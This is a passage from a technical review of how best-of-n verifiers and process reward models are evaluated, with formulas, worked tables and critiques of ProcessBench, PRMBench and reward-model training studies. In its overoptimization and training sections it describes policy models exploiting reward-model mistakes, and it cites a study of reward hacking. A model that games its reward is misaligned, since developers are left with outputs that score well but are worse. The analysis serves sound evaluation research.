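Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025; ICLR 2026) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that best-of-n accuracy on a problem depends only on this curve and on p, the policy model's chance of solving the problem with one sample. The formula comes from working out how often a wrong solution wins. Any given sample is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, set the threshold at its score, so that the verifier would accept a share F of wrong solutions and a share T of correct ones. Each of the other samples falls below this threshold with probability

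ψ(F) = (1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T).

The wrong sample wins if all n − 1 others fall below it. F is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and any of the n samples could be the winner, so

accuracy = 1 − n(1 − p) ∫ ψ(F)^(n−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

With a perfect verifier, T is always 1 and the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is pass@n. For any verifier, the formula at n = 2 becomes p² + 2p(1 − p) × area, because the choice is correct if both samples are correct, or if exactly one is and the verifier ranks the pair correctly. Best-of-2 therefore depends on the area under the whole curve.

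At very large n, only the part of the curve near the origin matters. If the curve leaves the origin with slope s, accuracy approaches

sp / (sp + 1 − p).

The slope is the ratio of T to F at the strictest thresholds. If some correct solutions outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above the origin and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

### Verifiers that change places

Suppose a policy model solves a problem 20% of the time, and three hypothetical verifiers choose among its solutions. The lenient verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones. The strict verifier accepts 20% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones. The third has a blind spot, giving its top score to 2% of wrong solutions and to no correct ones. It gives its middle score to 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and its bottom score to the rest. Each verifier breaks ties at random.

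*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) gives a formula for the best-of-n accuracy of accept-or-reject verifiers. Let q be the share of all samples that the verifier accepts. A pool of n samples contains at least one accepted solution with probability 1 − (1 − q)^n, and the choice is then correct with probability pT/q. If the verifier rejects every candidate, a random pick is correct with probability p(1 − T)/(1 − q). The strict verifier has q = 0.048, so it accepts something in only 32.5% of pools of eight. Its best-of-8 accuracy is 0.325 × 0.833 + 0.675 × 0.168, or 38.4%.

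| n | Lenient | Strict | Blind spot | pass@n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 29.6% | 23.0% | 30.6% | 36.0% |
| 4 | 38.4% | 28.7% | 43.7% | 59.0% |
| 8 | 42.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% | 83.2% |
| 16 | 42.9% | 53.1% | 51.0% | 97.2% |
| 64 | 42.9% | 80.5% | 23.7% | over 99.9% |
| 256 | 42.9% | 83.3% | 1.1% | over 99.9% |

The lenient verifier beats the strict one at n = 2 because the area under its curve is larger, 0.80 against 0.60. But the slope of its curve at the origin is only 0.9/0.3 = 3, so it can't get past 42.9%. The strict verifier's slope is 0.2/0.01 = 20, which gives a limit of 83.3%. It needs a large pool to approach that limit because it rejects most correct solutions.

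The verifier with the blind spot is the best of the three at n = 8 and the worst at n = 64. Only 1.6% of all samples are wrong solutions with the top score, but the verifier chooses wrongly whenever the pool contains one. That happens in 12% of pools of eight and 64% of pools of 64. The verifier's ROC curve runs flat along the bottom before it climbs. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy can fall as n grows only if the curve gets steeper somewhere as the threshold loosens, as this one does.

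They also prove that results at small n don't determine the limit. If a verifier's accuracy approaches a limit below 100%, then for any n, two other verifiers can match its accuracy as closely as desired up to that n, even though one eventually falls to 0% and the other rises to 100%. Assuming that the slope never increases rules out the fall to 0% but not the rise to 100%.

Dorner and colleagues checked the theory with Qwen3 and Llama models as verifiers, which scored each solution from 0 to 10. They sampled 1,000 solutions to each of a few GSM8K questions, estimated the verifiers' ROC curves, and used the curves to predict best-of-n accuracy closely. On one question, the verifiers had almost the same accuracy up to n = 3 and then diverged. Over the whole GSM8K test set, a 4B and a 32B verifier also had the same accuracy with few samples but not with many.

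They also show that rejection sampling, which draws one solution at a time and returns the first that the verifier accepts, approaches the same limit as best-of-n. It needs fewer samples on average, provided that the slope of the curve never increases. In the example, rejection sampling with the lenient verifier reaches 42.9% after an average of 2.4 samples (1/0.42). However, nobody knows in advance how many samples a problem will take.

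### Wrongly accepted programs

In 2024, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* gave an early warning about large n, based on programming tasks. It used the unit tests supplied with two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, as verifiers, then checked whether the accepted programs were correct with larger test suites. For most models, it used at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

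Weaker models had more of their programs wrongly accepted, which put a lower cap on their accuracy. Some could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited samples. This cap is the limit in the ROC formula. The slope in the earlier example is 10, and the formula gives the same 71% limit found there.

The experiment also found that the best number of attempts was often below 10, but this result depends on the penalty for accepting a wrong program. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrongly accepted one lost a set amount, and a task with no accepted program scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models shown. With smaller penalties, it was much higher for some models, including the Code Llama family. A best-of-8 test has no such penalty and always returns an answer, so these results don't imply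 that its accuracy would peak below n = 10.

Solutions accepted on later attempts are less likely to be correct because they come mostly from hard problems. Suppose half the problems are easy, with 50% of samples correct, and half are hard, with 2% correct. The verifier accepts every correct solution and 10% of wrong ones. Of the solutions accepted on the first attempt, 78% are correct, compared with 18% of those accepted only on the tenth, because by then nearly all the easy problems already have an accepted solution. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) warns of the same problem when developers sample heavily to collect training data.

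### How often accuracy really falls

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied a broader version of the problem, which they called overoptimization. If a system optimizes too hard against a learned reward model, its score keeps rising while its true performance gets worse. Researchers have since studied when this happens in best-of-n.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) explains how accuracy changes with n by comparing the scores of correct and wrong solutions. Whether accuracy rises from n = 1 to n = 2 depends on how often a correct solution outscores a wrong one. The trend at very large n depends on whether correct or wrong solutions have more extreme high scores. As n grows, accuracy can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

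If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, accuracy rises and then falls when wrong solutions have a lower average but a wider spread. The top wrong score catches up with the top correct one at roughly

n = exp(d² / 2g²),

where d is the difference between the averages and g the difference between the standard deviations. Accuracy starts to fall before this point. Suppose correct solutions score one point higher on average and have a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for wrong solutions is 1.4, the catch-up point is about 23 samples. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. A best-of-8 test could hardly measure the spread well enough to tell these cases apart.

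Yano and colleagues scored an existing collection of 10,000 solutions per problem, covering 2,878 combinations of problem and policy model in mathematics and programming. Most of the reward models gave correct solutions higher scores on average, and their scores for wrong solutions often varied more. In some settings, best-of-n accuracy fell as n grew.

Gui and colleagues found fewer declines. They had four reward models choose among 256 solutions to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, and no decline was statistically significant when the models saw both question and answer. They also tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public pools of 32 candidates. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top-scoring eighth of candidates was less accurate than the average candidate. All six were on MBPP+, a programming benchmark. Accuracy there with Eurus-RM-7B peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9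 points by n = 32. Three other reward models already did worse than a random pick at n = 2.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and Yano's pools were up to 40 times larger than those Gui and colleagues used for mathematics. For mathematics problems and a few dozen samples, results seem more likely to level off than to fall outright. Neither study tested PRMs, though.

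Small-n results can still be informative in practice. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where limiting n would help, using half of the data to make predictions and the other half to check them. The accuracy of the highest-scoring candidates predicted this with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98. The reward model's accuracy at ranking pairs, which is what best-of-2 measures, did almost as well at 0.97. The proofs show that small-n results aren't guaranteed to carry over, but reward models that rank pairs badly are still the first to suspect of doing worse at larger n.

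### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop at a smaller n. Gui and colleagues chose a limit on n for each combination using half of the data and tested it on the other half. Compared with always using 32 candidates, this gained 9.2 points on the six bad combinations but only 0.85 points on average over all 65. This method needs labelled answers. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that needs no labels. It splits a problem's answers into high-scoring and low-scoring groups and treats the first as correct and the second as wrong. The rule improved accuracy on the data where best-of-n had declined, but it can fail if the high-scoring answers are not the correct ones.

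Other methods change how the system chooses among candidates. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) adds a form of pessimism to the choice, on the theory that reward models overrate solutions unlike those they were trained on. The method's accuracy kept rising with n, while that of ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell. Soft best-of-n picks a candidate at random, giving higher-scoring ones better odds. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this with 75 candidates on models that control robots and found only modest benefits. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations.

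Sriraman and Block (2026) prove in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that ordinary best-of-n is an optimal way to produce responses that win comparisons against others, provided n is well chosen and the reward model is reasonable. They also offer a variant to remove the remaining risk of overoptimization. Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), however, conclude in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the gains from an imperfect verifier eventually level off. The possible gain depends on the share of correct solutions the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong solutions it accepts.

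### The best-of-64 results

Zhang and colleagues published best-of-64 results as well as best-of-8 results, both with the policy model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The table shows the majority vote, pass@64 and three of their twelve reward models: Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B (the ORM) and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B.

| Benchmark | maj@64 | 7B PRM | 72B ORM | 72B PRM | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
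| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 87.8 | 82.0 | 87.8 | 96.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 77.5 | 67.5 | 75.0 | 72.5 | 95.0 |
| Minerva Math | 34.6 | 33.8 | 37.5 | 38.6 | 56.6 |
| GaoKao 2023 En | 73.8 | 75.8 | 77.7 | 77.4 | 86.8 |
| OlympiadBench | 51.1 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 55.3 | 73.5 |
| Average | 56.3 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 59.2 | 76.3 |
| Average without AIME | 64.2 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 66.3 | 81.6 |

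The ORM leads the 72B PRM by 60.5 to 59.2, whereas at n = 8 the PRM led by 69.3 to 68.9. This reversal doesn't show that the ORM copes better with large pools, because the ORM's lead comes from AIME, where it solved 11 of 30 problems and the PRM solved 7. Without AIME, the PRM leads by 66.3 to 65.3. The PRM also solved 29 more problems than the ORM on MATH-500, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01), while a lead of four problems on AIME can't be significant.

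The best-of-8 and best-of-64 averages cover different benchmarks, and the scores on the benchmarks they share don't seem comparable either. On Minerva Math, the majority vote scored 41.2% with eight samples and 34.6% with 64, a drop of 18 problems. Such a large drop is surprising, though more votes can hurt when the most common answer is wrong. All twelve reward models also scored lower on Minerva Math in the best-of-64 test. Overoptimization can't explain the drop in the vote, which uses no reward model. Zhang's team may have changed the prompt, the sampling settings or the answer checker between the two tests. Joining the two sets of results into a curve would therefore make every reward model appear to get worse with n on Minerva Math, even if the change in the test caused the drop.

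### Which values of n to report

All the points on a curve should come from the same pools. A tester with 64 scored solutions per problem can use the formula given earlier to calculate best-of-n for every smaller n without sampling more. Doubling n from 1 up to 32 covers the range well. The point at n = 64 would be noisier than the others because it would rest on a single group per problem, so someone who cares most about that point should draw at least 128 solutions per problem. The graph should also show the majority vote and pass@n, and it should include the value of n that the deployed system will use.

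Even a short curve of scores against n is more informative than the best-of-8 score alone. In the invented example, the lenient verifier gains 8.8 points from n = 2 to n = 4 but only 4.0 from n = 4 to n = 8, so it is levelling off. The strict verifier gains 5.7 points and then almost 10, so a larger pool looks worth trying. Someone who saw only the best-of-8 scores, 42.4% and 38.4%, would choose the lenient one. But even the full curve up to n = 8 is not enough to predict that the score of the verifier with the blind spot is about to decline. Its gains have slowed from 13.1 points to 9.1, which could just as well be the start of a plateau.

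*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* averages scores over pools of 8 to 128, which makes a ranking depend less on one choice of n. But a rising curve and a falling one can have the same average, so the score at each n is still needed. A benchmark's curve also averages over problems, so it can stay flat while accuracy rises on easy problems and falls on hard ones. Plotting the two groups separately would show this.

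Testing on 500 problems takes 32,000 solutions with pools of 64, compared with 4,000 with pools of eight. A tester who can generate only eight solutions per problem can still report results for n = 1, 2, 4 and 8, but those results support claims about the reward model only for pools of up to eight.

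## Checking that a high score reflects real verification

A reward model can choose well from pools of every size without checking the reasoning in the solutions. Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM can even get a higher best-of-n score by missing errors. A PRM that penalizes a solution for reaching the right answer through faulty reasoning may choose one with a wrong answer instead, which lowers its best-of-n score. A PRM that misses the faulty reasoning doesn't run this risk. Developers who keep whichever version of a PRM has the highest best-of-n score could therefore end up with one that judges answers instead of steps.

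### Finding the first error

Testing this argument requires a separate measure of how well PRMs judge steps. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had twelve open Qwen and Llama models solve problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then marked the first wrong step in each solution, or marked the whole solution as correct. Solutions were kept only if at least three annotators agreed, out of a maximum of five. This removed about 30% of the solutions, so the remaining 3,400 may be easier to judge than typical ones.

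Only the first error counts, because the steps after it are hard to label. In the pencil problem, a solution that wrongly assumes the pupils take 23 pencils may go on to calculate 60 − 23 = 37, which is valid arithmetic but starts from a wrong number.

A PRM gives scores, so the tester needs a threshold to turn them into a verdict. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, the first step that scores below 0.5 counts as the predicted error. If no step does, the prediction is that the solution is correct. Let E be the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the exact first wrong step, and C the share of correct solutions in which it raises no false alarm. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

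F1 = 2 × E × C / (E + C).

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a PRM can't score well by accepting every solution. On the Omni-MATH problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd accepted 95.0% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones. The plain average of these is 49.5, while F1 is 7.7. The overall ProcessBench score is the average F1 over the four sources.

A low F1 can also come from a badly placed threshold. A PRM that scored correct steps about 0.95 and wrong steps about 0.60 would rank solutions well in a best-of-n test, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would flag no errors.

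### A reversed ranking

Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs from the same 7B model with step labels from different sources. They produced the automatic labels by Monte Carlo estimation, sampling eight continuations from each step. For the third row of the table, a 72B language model judged the steps of the same solutions used in the second row.

| Source of step labels | Training solutions | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 |
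|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Automatic (Zhang's data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The last three rows are in opposite orders on the two tests, which first made Zhang and colleagues suspicious of best-of-n. The first row doesn't fit the pattern, since that PRM came last on both.

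The evidence for the best-of-8 half of the reversal is weak. The PRM with Zhang's automatic labels beat the one with human labels by an average of 1.0 point over seven benchmarks, but 0.7 of that comes from Minerva Math. It scored 41.9% there against 37.1%, a lead of 13 problems out of 272. That lead is statistically significant only if the two PRMs disagreed on at most 37 problems, and the gap on Minerva is also the most extreme of the seven. Without Minerva, the three PRMs' average scores are within 0.4 points of each other.

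The pattern across benchmarks doesn't match the explanation well either. A PRM that rejects all faulty reasoning has to pick a wrong answer only when every correct answer in the pool came from faulty reasoning. If half of all correct answers did, independently, this would happen in 50% of pools with one correct answer but only 6% of pools with four. The losses should therefore be largest on hard problems, where pools contain fewer correct answers. Yet on OlympiadBench the PRM trained on human labels scored slightly higher than the one trained on automatic labels, 44.0% against 43.6%. The published scores don't show whether the human-label PRM lost its 13 Minerva problems by rejecting faulty reasoning or by choosing badly.

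The ProcessBench evidence is much stronger. The percentages correspond to about 1,911 correct verdicts out of 3,400 for the PRM with human labels and 1,253 for the one with automatic labels. Chance can't explain a gap of more than 650. On OlympiadBench, the PRM with automatic labels found the first error in 12.7% of the faulty solutions and wrongly flagged errors in more than half of the correct ones.

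Part of this gap reflects what the PRMs were trained to predict. Zhang's automatic labels mark a step as correct if any of the eight continuations reaches the right answer, so a wrong step that the policy model can recover from is labeled correct, while ProcessBench counts it as an error. The safest conclusion is that best-of-8 barely distinguishes three PRMs that differ greatly in their ability to find errors.

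### Correct answers with faulty steps

Zhang and colleagues' argument depends on how PRMs treat false positives. ProcessBench contains 521 false positives, which make up 3.5% of the solutions with correct answers on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Zhang and colleagues measured how often each PRM found the error. The table shows seven of the eleven PRMs, with the number of solutions in brackets. The combined column is calculated from the published percentages and includes seven GSM8K solutions.

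| PRM | MATH (94) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) | All (521) | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 65.6 | 69.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 | 55.7 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 | 33.4 | 64.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | 27.7 | 18.0 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 62.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 26.6 | 14.3 | 13.1 | 16.5 | 64.8 |
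| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 18.1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.7 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 64.3 |

The published averages give each benchmark equal weight, so the seven GSM8K solutions count as much as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Skywork-PRM-7B therefore averages 27.8%, although it found only about 86 of the 521 errors.

These results are better evidence than the reversed ranking. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B have the same best-of-8 score, but the first found almost three times as many errors. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd missed more than 96% of the errors but had a higher best-of-8 score than EurusPRM-Stage2, which found six times as many. A best-of-8 score in the middle of this table is almost useless for judging whether a PRM detects faulty reasoning.

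The two PRMs with the highest ProcessBench F1 are also the best at choosing answers in best-of-8, so a PRM can do well on both tests. Across all eleven PRMs, the rank correlation between best-of-8 and ProcessBench F1 is 0.53. It falls to 0.14 without the top two, which Zhang's team built with both tests in mind.

### Judging steps or judging answers

Zhang and colleagues also checked which step of a solution each PRM scores lowest. That step has the most influence on the choice when the tester multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. For four PRMs (both EurusPRM versions, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B), it was the final step, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of the solutions. If every step in a ten-step solution were equally likely to score lowest, the share would be 10%. Zhang's own two PRMs had much lower shares than the other four.

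They conclude that tuning for best-of-n has turned these PRMs into something close to ORMs. The scores fit that explanation, but they could also result from training on Monte Carlo labels. With a PRM trained this way, such as Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, the estimated chance of success can keep falling after a mistake until the solution reaches a wrong answer, so the last score would often be the lowest even without tuning for best-of-n. Either way, a best-of-8 score for such a PRM depends heavily on how it scores the answer. A tester can measure this by rescoring the same pool without the final steps and seeing how far the accuracy drops.

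The distinction between the two kinds of reward model is also unclear because an ORM can be used to locate errors in individual steps. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an ORM, score each solution truncated after every step, and used the scores to locate the first error. Its F1 was 38.9, higher than that of seven of the eleven PRMs.

### Planted errors

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, tested a wider range of faults. They took correct solutions from an earlier dataset and had GPT-4o rewrite them to include a specific kind of flaw, such as a redundant step, circular reasoning, a contradiction or a missing condition. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and judged more than 92% of the changes correct. Models get a PRMScore, which combines F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. People scored 83.8, the best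 language models 68.8, and random guessing 50.

Several PRMs accepted far too many wrong steps. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95% of the correct steps but caught only 13% of the wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily hurt its performance in best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters.

Song and colleagues then compared PRMScore with best-of-8 results on MATH and OlympiadBench for seven PRMs. The rank agreement, measured by Somers' D, was −0.05 on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). Math-Shepherd-7B had a PRMScore of 47.0, worse than guessing, but a best-of-8 score of 74.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had a higher PRMScore, 65.5, but a slightly lower best-of-8 score, 73.4%.

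They take this as a sign that step-level and outcome-level tests measure different things. That may be right, but seven PRMs are too few to establish it. Their best-of-8 averages run from 72.7% to 75.1%, so small errors could easily reorder them, and scores this close together would correlate weakly with almost any other measure. The near-zero correlation also depends on one model. The two tests put ten pairs of PRMs in the same order and ten in opposite orders, but without Math-Shepherd-7B the count becomes nine to five in favour of agreement.

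### Checking the steps of agents

Judging individual steps matters more for agents, because an agent can finish its task but delete a file or send a wrong email on the way. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,000 records of agents searching the web, calling tools and dealing with simulated customers. Two people labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful (+1), neutral (0) or harmful (−1), and agreed on 89.1% of the steps before discussing the rest. The neutral label covers reasonable exploration that makes no progress, such as opening a page that turns out not to exist. After a mistake, later steps that depend on it also count as harmful until the agent corrects it.

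Here too, successful attempts often contained mistakes. Between 3.8% and 14.0% of their steps were harmful, depending on the type of task. Gemini 3 Flash with thinking mode on did best of the 20 language models tested as judges. It labelled 81.6% of the steps correctly but gave the right verdict on the first harmful step in only 65.8% of the records. Even strong judges tended to mark neutral and harmful steps as helpful.

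Unlike Song's team, Fan and colleagues found that judges that were more accurate on steps also tended to be more accurate on final outcomes, with a correlation of 0.81 across the 20 judges. The judges ranged from a 3B model to the strongest commercial ones, so differences in general ability probably explain much of the correlation. PRMs of similar size and quality could still differ in the way Zhang and colleagues describe.

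Step labels also helped judges choose between attempts. Five of the judges picked from eight attempts at each task in GAIA, a set of research tasks for agents. Taking the first attempt a judge considered successful solved between 35.9% and 56.6% of the tasks, depending on the judge. All five did better when they used their step labels to choose among the attempts they considered successful, and the best result rose to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 53 tasks, so the gains would range from one task to eight.

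### When only the answer matters

Someone who wants a reward model only for choosing answers can reasonably ignore most of this. If the chosen answer is right, an error in the reasoning does no harm, and a PRM that rejects the solution makes the system worse. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that orders all outputs correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, whatever its scores are otherwise. Of the three PRMs in the reversed ranking, the one with Zhang's automatic labels was the best at choosing answers, although majority voting beat all three.

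A high ProcessBench score doesn't guarantee usefulness either. As the section on greedy search described, a PRM trained on step labels was slightly better at finding errors than a version trained on final answers, but about ten points worse at guiding beam search.

The defence is weaker when somebody will read the solution, because a student who copies the method or an engineer who reuses the derivation with other numbers needs the steps to be right. It is also weaker when the deployed system faces different problems from the test. A PRM that recognises plausible answers to school problems may do poorly when the answers are unfamiliar, whereas an ability to check steps seems more likely to carry over. The PRM trained on human labels provides some support for this. Its labels covered only MATH problems, but it was the best of its group at finding errors on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

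Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting a step-level score alongside best-of-n. Claiming that a PRM verifies reasoning requires both scores, but comparing best-of-n with the majority vote is enough to claim that it picks correct answers.

### Whether the ranking carries over to training

Many developers want a reward model to train a policy model with reinforcement learning. The policy model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A reward model that chooses well from a fixed pool may still be a poor guide for training, because the policy model changes as it trains and can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Liu and colleagues conclude from existing comparisons that PRMs help more clearly with choosing answers than with reinforcement learning, where rewards for the final outcome can work better.

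Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared the two uses in *RewardBench 2*, with reward models that score whole answers. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one good answer and three bad ones, on topics from mathematics to safety. They also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers from an 8B policy model on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-16 results was 0.87. A correlation across so many reward models of widely varying quality is far more reliable than one across seven similar models, but it doesn't show that RewardBench 2 can separate two good ones.

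Training results followed the benchmark much less closely. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same policy model with PPO, starting from an average score of 54.1. Poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all brought the policy model to about 60. Some of the reward models that scored highest at choosing answers hardly helped in training, because they came from a different base model than the policy model or had learned from different kinds of prompts.

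Razin and colleagues explain this by noting that best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while training also depends on the distances between them. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer that the policy model is likely to write, the training algorithm gets little information about which answers to reinforce. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the scores on the policy model's own answers. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Stretching the scores doesn't solve the problem if they differ widely only on answers that the policy model almost never writes.

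The researchers tested this by training a 2.8B policy model, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. One reward model ranked every pair of answers correctly but had a variance of only 0.111. It improved the policy model much more slowly than reward models that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy model's own pairs correctly but had variances from 0.314 to 0.630. Over the first pass through the data, variance correlated with the true improvement at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated with it at 0.94. These correlations appear to rest on six reward models, one of which the researchers built to make the point. Accuracy mattered more in longer runs, when inaccurate reward models stopped helping sooner or began to do harm.

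Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) compare best-of-n with training more directly in *Personalized RewardBench*. Each item in their benchmark is a pair of good answers, only one of which suits a particular user's needs. They ranked six reward models by benchmark accuracy, best-of-16 results and PPO training results, all with a 0.5B policy model. The benchmark ranking had a correlation of 0.26 with the best-of-16 ranking and 0.37 with the PPO ranking. They present this as an improvement over earlier personalised benchmarks, but with only six reward models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both best-of-16 and PPO.

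The two practical tests agreed much better with each other, ranking the six reward models in the same order except that the fourth and fifth were swapped (correlation 0.94, p = 0.017). This is the best evidence here that best-of-n can predict the results of training, but it comes from two families of reward models and one very small policy model. None of the reward models was from the policy model's family, so the test couldn't reveal the mismatch that Malik and colleagues found.

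A gain in best-of-16 selection did not guarantee a gain in training. Selecting among the untrained policy model's answers with any of the six reward models raised the score above that model's average of 0.136. But after PPO, two of the six policy models scored below that average. Selecting answers with internlm2-20b-reward raised the score to 0.179, while training with it lowered the score to 0.077.

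A tester who has saved the scores from a best-of-n test can use them to calculate the variance within each pool, after putting the reward models on a common scale. If the pools came from the policy model that the developer plans to train, a very low variance suggests that training will be slow. A high variance does not prove that a reward model is good, because the model can separate answers widely and still rank them wrongly. Resolving the remaining uncertainty requires a short training run with the intended policy model.
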